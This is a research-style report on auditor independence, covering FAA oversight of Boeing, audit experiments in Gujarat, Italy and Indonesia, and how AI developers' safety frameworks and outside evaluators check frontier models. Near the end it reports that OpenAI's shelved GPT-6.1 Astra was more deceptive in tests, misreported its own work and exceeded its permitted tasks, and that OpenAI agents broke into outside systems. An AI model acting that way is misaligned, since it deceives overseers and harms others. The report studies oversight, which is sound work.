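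Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees in June 2019 and March 2020. A later report by the Senate Commerce Committee, based on whistleblowers' accounts, described a similar conflict at the engine maker General Electric, where an engineer had to both prepare engines for tests and conduct the tests on the FAA's behalf.

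FAA managers also overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to findings summarised in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The House Transportation Committee's report, written by staff of the then Democratic majority, called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Moving inspectors from the company to the government will not fix everything if the regulator's managers defer to the company.

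Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and provide them with FAA safety advisers. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems.

In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had failed to refit four bolts. That was a manufacturing fault, not a design fault, so it provides little evidence about the new certification rules.

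The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of making the final check on each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing do some of these checks again, with FAA staff and Boeing employees taking alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore regularly compare the two groups' results.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk staff and compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The two arrangements are less alike than the comparison suggests.

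| | Bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | By law | By invitation |
| Power to compel changes | Orders, fines and removal of executives | None |
| Numbers | 15 at Silicon Valley Bank in late 2022, and more at the largest banks | Six |
| Rotation and later jobs | Supervisors rotate lead examiners, and senior examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined | No legal requirement |
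| Comparison between firms | The same examination at several banks | One developer so far |
| Publication | Findings and ratings normally secret | Allowed without prior approval, with limited redactions |

The most important difference may be the legal right of entry, which means a bank can't dismiss examiners it dislikes. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports a plan in which Amodei presented the access as something Anthropic would provide on its own. An invited evaluator has to consider whether a harsh report will affect the next invitation, even if the company never threatens to stop inviting them.

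Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab, and that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Krell expected the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The gap in numbers is real but easy to overstate, since Silicon Valley Bank had only 15 examiners. The bank failed mainly because supervisors acted too slowly on what those examiners had already found. More evaluators would help METR find faults but would not give it any power to have them fixed.

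Rotating examiners stops them from becoming too friendly with the people they examine, but at Silicon Valley Bank the change to a new team in 2021 set supervision back by months while the newcomers learned about the bank. Each handover would be harder in AI because the technology changes so quickly.

INPO is in some ways a closer comparison, because it also enters by agreement and depends on borrowed experts. But INPO has an insurer that reads its reports, rival companies that all suffer if one of them has an accident, and a regulator that can shut a plant. AI developers might feel a similar shared interest after a serious accident, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island.

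Amodei has asked for some of this public backing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block dangerous models, with the FAA as an example. When the 737 MAX was certified, the testers worked for the manufacturer, and the FAA's managers overruled its own experts. Using third parties would avoid only the first of these faults.

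Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards for AI audits, including accreditation, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The good marks that Washington gave the San Francisco supervisors suggest that such a body should take no part in the audits it grades.

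METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it is free to publish its findings. Examiners keep quiet because a public warning could start a run on a bank. A warning that an AI developer's controls are weak would embarrass the company but wouldn't usually weaken the controls further, as long as it left out details that would help an attacker. The main reason for secrecy in banking therefore applies only weakly to AI, and an evaluator who can't order a company to fix a problem can at least tell the public that the company hasn't fixed it.

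## Experiments and statistical studies of auditor independence

Experiments can show how auditors' reports depend on who chooses and pays them, because researchers change the auditors' terms at randomly chosen sites and compare those sites with the rest. Case histories don't allow this comparison. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a secret programme, so the best evidence comes from audits of factories, village roads and company accounts.

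### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required yearly pollution audits at many of its dirtier factories. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports.

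Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the auditors' pollution readings were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

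The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
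3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating. Auditors reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports. A reading just under the limit kept the plant legal and probably attracted less attention than a very low one.

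Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

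About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the breach was small.

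The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest, because a few very dirty plants under the old system influence the average. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

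### Choice, payment and re-checks

The four changes came as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The data still give some hints.

| Change | How it could have helped | Separate evidence from Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant can't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss an honest one | None |
| Central payment at a higher fee | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the plant, and the fee covers the real work | Extra income alone didn't make auditors honest, because firms that earned the higher fee still reported differently at plants under the old system |
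| Re-checks | A false reading may come to light | Tentative: auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after an unexpected re-check |
| Pay for accuracy | Honest work earns more | Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began, but there was no randomly chosen group without it |

The changes probably depended on one another. An auditor paid more but not re-checked could take the money and keep inventing readings. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

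An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Until 2011, mayors in effect chose the accountants who checked their towns' budgets. The national government then replaced this with a random draw but kept the rules on auditors' pay the same. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, which happened at different times between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses a sample of 5,603 municipalities to compare towns that switched early with those that had not yet switched.

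Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% won a second term. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The improvement was larger where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, and it also seemed larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. Both patterns suggest that local ties and the prospect of another term had made the old auditors more lenient.

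Besides changing who chose the auditor, the reform ended reappointment and brought thousands of new people into the work. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audit reports, and these auditors also advise the towns they check. Vannutelli's later summary reports that the benefits grew with the auditor's expertise, so some of the gain from independence may be lost if the new auditor knows too little. In 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit boards.

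### Who pays for factory audits and credit ratings

Many multinational companies make their suppliers follow a code of conduct on working conditions and use private auditors to check. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits that one large firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team was all male, had less experience or training, or included someone who had audited the factory before.

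These findings complicate the argument that insiders find more because they know the organisation. Auditors with more general experience and training reported more violations, but those who already knew a particular factory reported fewer there. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and may grow friendly with the managers. Both problems could affect internal auditors, since they audit the same organisation every time.

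*Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier account of the research, described trained and experienced auditors as more stringent, but a stringent audit isn't necessarily accurate. Nobody re-checked the factories, so the true number of violations is unknown. Nobody assigned audit teams or payment arrangements at random either, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply have better factories. The result on payment is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat result, though it supports the same conclusion.

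Undetected violations in these factories can be fatal. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

Duflo and colleagues also cite two studies of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. This second result is encouraging for internal audit because the less business-oriented team did better even though both teams had the same employer.

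### More outside audits in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) varied the likelihood of an outside audit rather than the auditor's terms. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. The central government's auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, 283 of the villages, in randomly chosen subdistricts, learned that the auditors would certainly come.

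When the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers estimated what each had cost. They dug ten holes in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and they asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared these estimates with what the village said it had spent. His team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost during construction without any theft.

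The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, a fall of about eight percentage points, but the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. When Olken compared only villages in the same group of subdistricts, missing spending on the roads alone fell by 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance. When he included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, the fall was about nine points under every method.

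Most of the benefit seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an interim audit did no better than those still waiting for their first. The three-factor formula does not include this deterrent effect.

Almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found at least one fault in 90% of the villages, but most faults were procedural, such as missing receipts, and few if any could have supported a prosecution. Officials probably had more to fear from local embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and missing spending there fell to about 6%. Officials also gave more project jobs to their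 relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, so some officials may have replaced one kind of favour with another.

Olken also tested checks by the villagers themselves. Sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on total losses, with or without anonymous comment forms. But the forms did seem to reduce losses when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the comments were more favourable and losses did not fall, probably because the heads had given the forms to people who liked the project. An outside auditor has the same problem when the audited organisation chooses which staff the auditor will interview.

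The study compares more outside auditing with less, so it can't show how outside auditors compare with internal ones. It also covers a single round of audits, and villages might learn to bribe auditors who kept returning. Results from Brazil are more encouraging about the long run. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) studied municipalities that the Brazilian government selected at random for audit. The audited municipalities used fewer staff to provide the same services and hired more on merit, and these changes lasted four to five years.

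### Audit firms that US inspectors could not reach

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its mandate includes foreign firms, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used these refusals to compare auditors who could expect an inspection with those who could not.

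Auditors within the inspectors' reach were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These are indirect signs of better audits, since an auditor might issue more warnings simply out of caution. Governments also did not refuse access at random, so countries that keep inspectors out may differ from others in their laws, business habits and enforcement.

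Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, followed up by studying foreign companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used an accounting firm that the board could inspect. The board had no responsibility for these companies' audits, yet the audits improved after the firm's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection alone. This suggests that inspections changed how the firms worked in general. In Olken's study, by contrast, an actual visit added nothing measurable to the effect of the threat. Perhaps an accounting firm learns more from an inspector's criticism than a village building one road does.

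China long refused access to the board's inspectors, partly on the ground that audit files might contain state secrets. It gave way in 2022, after Congress had passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. This shows that a government can drop a secrecy objection when refusing access has serious enough consequences. In May 2023 the board published its first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined at two firms. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so this isn't a fair estimate of the usual failure rate.

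### Studies of internal auditors

Companies have some freedom in how they calculate profits, and managers can use it to make results look better or smoother than they are. Accountants call this earnings management. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) tested whether companies with better internal audit had less of it. The study scored each company's internal audit department on six features, including its staff's experience and training, whom it reported to, and its size.

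Companies with better internal audit showed less earnings management by two measures. They made fewer unexplained accounting adjustments and were less likely to just meet or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts. But neither measure proves that anyone manipulated the accounts. A well-run company may also have both good auditors and honest managers, without one causing the other.

*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) describes the earlier evidence, including this study, as weaker than intuition would suggest. It proposes that competence and independence must occur together, and tests this with a survey of 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies. Financial reporting was better where internal auditors were both competent and independent, as DeAngelo's definition would predict. The survey covers only one year and relies partly on auditors' descriptions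 of their own departments.

The prospect of a management job can also threaten an internal auditor's independence. Many companies use internal audit as a training post, where promising staff spend a few years before moving into management. This attracts able people and teaches future managers about controls, but it also means that auditors examine people who may soon be their bosses.

Messier, Reynolds, Simon and Wood (2011) found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit jobs as training posts. In their experiment, external auditors rated internal auditors in these posts as less objective, but no less competent. The higher fees suggest that external auditors relied less on their work, though companies that use training posts may also differ in other ways that raise fees. Christ, Masli, Sharp and Wood (2015), in *Rotational internal audit programs and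 financial reporting quality*, found lower-quality financial reporting at companies that rotated staff through internal audit. Some controls, such as an effective audit committee, appeared to offset the harm. Government agencies and AI developers could face the same problem if they staff internal audit with people who expect to return to the teams they audit.

Formal independence does not always go with better results. Until a US law stopped it after 2002, a listed company could hire its external auditor to do its internal audit as well. *Internal audit outsourcing and the risk of misleading or fraudulent financial reporting* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2012) found a lower risk of misleading accounts at companies that had used this arrangement, although critics had feared that the accounting firm would go easy on such a lucrative client. The firm's deeper knowledge of the client may have outweighed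 the conflict of interest. But companies chose the arrangement themselves, and those with nothing to hide may have been more willing to give one firm such full access.

All these studies concern listed companies, which must also have an external audit. They can show that good internal audit adds something to external audit, but not that it can replace external audit. A direct test would compare organisations that have both internal audit and an outside check with similar ones that have only internal audit.

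### How well the findings apply to secret programmes

Central payment should be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy, because no one new has to learn the secret. Congress already funds the larger inspectors general separately from the programmes they audit, and a common fund could similarly pay for evaluations of AI models. But there is little evidence that central payment works on its own.

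Re-checks also suit secret work fairly well, since the second auditor needs to see only a sample. If an auditor invents five readings and someone repeats a random 20% of all readings, there is a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the invented ones. But many secret programmes have nothing as simple as a pollution reading to repeat. A second auditor could examine the same database searches at an intelligence agency, or the same logs from an AI agent, and judge them independently. Two honest experts might still disagree about whether a surveillance programme is legal or whether an AI model would deceive its overseers, so a mismatch would not show that the first auditor had cheated.

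Random assignment needs a large supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants. A special access programme might have three auditors with the right clearance and skills, and its managers would soon know all of them well. New auditors would spend months learning the programme. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work, and the Italian results also support using experts. For a secret programme, it may be best to draw from a small group of experts and give each a single term of several years.

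The effects on behaviour are less likely to carry over to secret programmes than the effects on honesty. Operators of the dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut pollution because they expected the regulator to punish them, and village heads in Java had to face their neighbours and voters. The manager of a secret programme may not have to worry about either.

The 80% fall in Gujarat is also a poor forecast for other places, because the system there was very corrupt beforehand. An inspector general with legal protection and a separate budget probably files fewer false reports in the first place. But a dishonest auditor is less likely to be exposed in a secret programme, so better terms for auditors might matter more there. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

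An intelligence agency or AI developer could collect such data itself. It could randomly assign audits to its own staff or to outsiders bound by confidentiality, and plant a few known faults in each. If the auditors couldn't tell planted faults from real ones, the number of planted faults they reported would reflect both their skill and their willingness to deliver bad news.

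## What AI developers' documents show about their internal checks

Without such experiments, outsiders have to judge AI developers' internal checks mainly from published policies and the few decisions that become public.

### Who checks safety decisions

OpenAI produces one report on a new model's dangerous capabilities and another on the planned protections. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject this recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, updated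 in 2026, quotes two further provisions, which allow leaders to decide without the group's participation and the board to reverse their decisions.

Anthropic gives the job of internal checking to one person, the responsible scaling officer. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, this officer and the chief executive approve each risk report and make the final decision on any release that depends on it. They then send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

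Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to any of several recipients, including at least one executive who does not answer to the responsible scaling officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones. These rules reduce the risk that Floyd Paseman ran at the CIA when he confided in an inspector general who was an old friend of the man he suspected. Anthropic also promises to show the full risk report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to hide a false statement.

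Google DeepMind has become less open about who reviews its decisions. Version 2.0 of its safety framework named three councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function", as Stelling and colleagues point out. Readers of version 3.0 can't tell whether the councils still do the same work.

| Body | Appoints and dismisses | Pays | May see | Reports to | May publish |
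|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, from among its own leaders | OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, and other relevant material | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI publishes findings for major releases |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its members are OpenAI directors | OpenAI | Reports it requires from the leadership | The full board | OpenAI decides |
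| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Anthropic; the policy doesn't specify who | Anthropic | Full risk reports, major contracts and reports of breaches | Decides with the chief executive, then informs the board and the trust | Anthropic publishes risk reports with redactions |
| Google DeepMind's review bodies | Not stated in version 3.0 | Google | Not stated | Not stated | No commitment to publish test results |

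None of these is an internal auditor as the profession defines the role. Anthropic's officer approves releases, oversees and interprets the policy, and receives complaints about breaches of it, whereas internal auditors must not give assurance on anything they run. OpenAI's advisory group is closer to the second line, since it advises and challenges but does not decide. An internal auditor would normally report to a body like OpenAI's board committee. The committee can demand reports, but they come from the leadership it is supposed to oversee.

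Anthropic has a team whose explicit job is to demonstrate how the company's alignment methods could fail, and it published this team's review of a 2025 report on sabotage risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes a review process before staff start using a new model internally, and includes an assessment of the risk analysis by Anthropic's own AI system, Claude. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer of its own risks, though it may catch errors.

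### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores ran from 0%, for a practice that the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, with 25% for limited information and 75% for substantial detail. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency between companies.

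| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. Microsoft earned it by placing its framework under the company's general internal audit, but it wasn't clear whether those auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedures. Anthropic got 25% for mentioning internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments, but it didn't describe an audit function.

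External review was more common but narrow. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could establish that a risk report went through the right approvals, but not that its conclusion was wrong. All 12 companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

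The percentages measure only how much each company's framework covers these checks. Anthropic's 25%, for example, means that its framework contains a little about internal audit. A company could have excellent auditors and never mention them. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the summary of test results that its framework had led people to expect. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company could score well on external audit and still hire an incompetent auditor.

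The ranking depends on the method too. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall and scored highest for external audit. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score. The finding on internal audit seems more reliable than the ranking, because noticing that a document never mentions auditors takes much less judgement than choosing between 25% and 50%.

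### What later versions changed

The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, and introduced risk reports every three to six months. In April the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic (2026)). In version 3.4, the company promises to "regularly" review its own implementation of the policy, but does not specify who will do this or whether the results go to the board, so Anthropic's score for internal audit would probably not rise much.

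Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was vaguer than version 2.0 in other ways. For example, in version 2.0 the company promised to update its written safety arguments by testing them and revising its view of the threats, whereas under version 3.0 it "may" update them if monitoring after release suggests a need.

OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. In August the company had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the framework's highest level for hacking, "Critical" (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to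 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Revising a safety policy is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it makes the policy a weak constraint. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's board must approve each change and the company publishes a record of it.

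A 2024 case shows both the value and the limits of internal review. Anthropic checked its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It published these lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well produce better tests, as the company argued, but a company normally can't relax a regulator's rule after breaking it.

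### Proposals for a third line

Schuett expected an internal audit function to bring three main benefits. First, auditors could check whether the company's safety tests work. Tests can mislead because nobody ran the relevant one, because a model behaves differently outside the laboratory, because the people who built the model interpret the results, or because the model hides what it can do. Auditors could use early test results to predict later ones and check how often the predictions were right. They could also attend meetings and interview staff to learn whether people follow the intent of the safety framework when a pause would be expensive, or only meet its formal requirements.

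Auditors could also give the board information that doesn't come from the executives. Most directors work part-time and depend on managers for information. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some members felt he had withheld important information. Most of those directors soon left and Altman returned. Schuett admits it is hard to know whether an internal auditor would have changed anything, but the episode shows how much can depend on whether a board trusts the executives who inform it.

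Internal audit could also help whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could take the concern to an auditor who reports to the board, without revealing secrets outside the company. This works only if staff believe the auditor is independent of management. Because managers can capture internal audit, Schuett also wants outside auditors and eventually regulation, so that developers do not "grade their own homework".

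In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described how such a function could operate. They favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The outsiders add expertise and credibility, and the most sensitive material can stay with the audit executive. But outsiders who work from answers prepared by insiders, rather than from the evidence itself, again see only what insiders select. Auditors hired from the company's own safety teams may have to judge controls they recently helped to design, though a waiting period would reduce this problem.

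Audits are harder to time in AI than in most industries. Internal auditors normally examine high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three could appear between yearly audits. They suggest yearly audits for governance and other stable areas, more frequent ones after serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of computer logs. They also suggest quick reviews of new problems, but these take six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Auditing everything every quarter would take safety staff away from their own work.

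Gomez and colleagues assume that governance changes slowly and that an audit of it therefore stays useful for longer. The first assumption now looks doubtful at Anthropic, which issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, although several of the changes were small.

They divide the information an auditor might need into four tiers:

1. Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, carries little security risk, and the auditor needs it even to plan the work.
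2. Procedural information describes how staff should carry out the policies. It lets an auditor judge whether a control is well designed, but it could help an attacker get around the control.
3. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff really use the control.
4. Technical information includes logs, detailed test results and model weights. Auditors need it to check claims about a model directly, and its theft could do the most damage.

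A company can limit the risk by giving auditors access for a short time or in a secure room where it monitors them. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, limited access to the private reasoning of two models. If a company still withholds technical information, the auditors should say that they can offer only limited assurance. This rule seems important for internal auditors too, since a board might otherwise assume that its own staff had seen everything.

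### When internal tests stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest public example of an internal safety check stopping a product. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

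The decision held back a model that Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. The delay was short, however, since the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In terms of F × R × A, staff found a fault and reported it, and the company acted before any customer had the model. Cost analysts on the Navy's A-12 aircraft also found a fault in time, but their warnings didn't reach the person who needed them.

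Outsiders can confirm little more than that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned and that a named executive gave safety as the reason. Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the original press report did not name them. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't judge how badly the model failed. The public accounts also leave open whether the Safety Advisory Group advised against the release and whether the leadership needed persuading. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions worrying results from the UK's AI Security Institute, but those were for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so they don't confirm OpenAI's findings about the newer model.

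OpenAI had reasons besides safety to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, and the company was under scrutiny because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. A model that customers would love and that is dangerous mainly to other people would be a harder test of an internal check.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a developer can be more cautious than its documents require, since Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause from its policy nine months earlier. But Amodei is one of the two people who make final release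 decisions under that policy, so the pause reveals little about whether the responsible scaling officer could stop a release that Amodei wanted.

To learn that, outsiders would need to know how often the people who check safety have objected and what happened next. OpenAI could publish how many times its advisory group has recommended against a release and how many times the leadership has overruled it. Anthropic could publish the number of reported breaches, which it already gives its board every quarter. None of these figures would reveal how a model works or help anyone attack it.

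## What outside reviewers found when AI developers let them in

Some outsiders have seen much more than the published documents. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, so readers can compare METR's conclusions with Anthropic's own on the same models.

METR's verdicts became more critical over that period. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. In May 2026, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still accepted the company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. In November, METR found that Anthropic's latest public report "overall understates" how much the company's research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

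| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | What METR saw | Redactions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | The full report, a draft internal review, written answers, calls with staff | Small, and justified in METR's view | Anthropic corrected a claim about training, and METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
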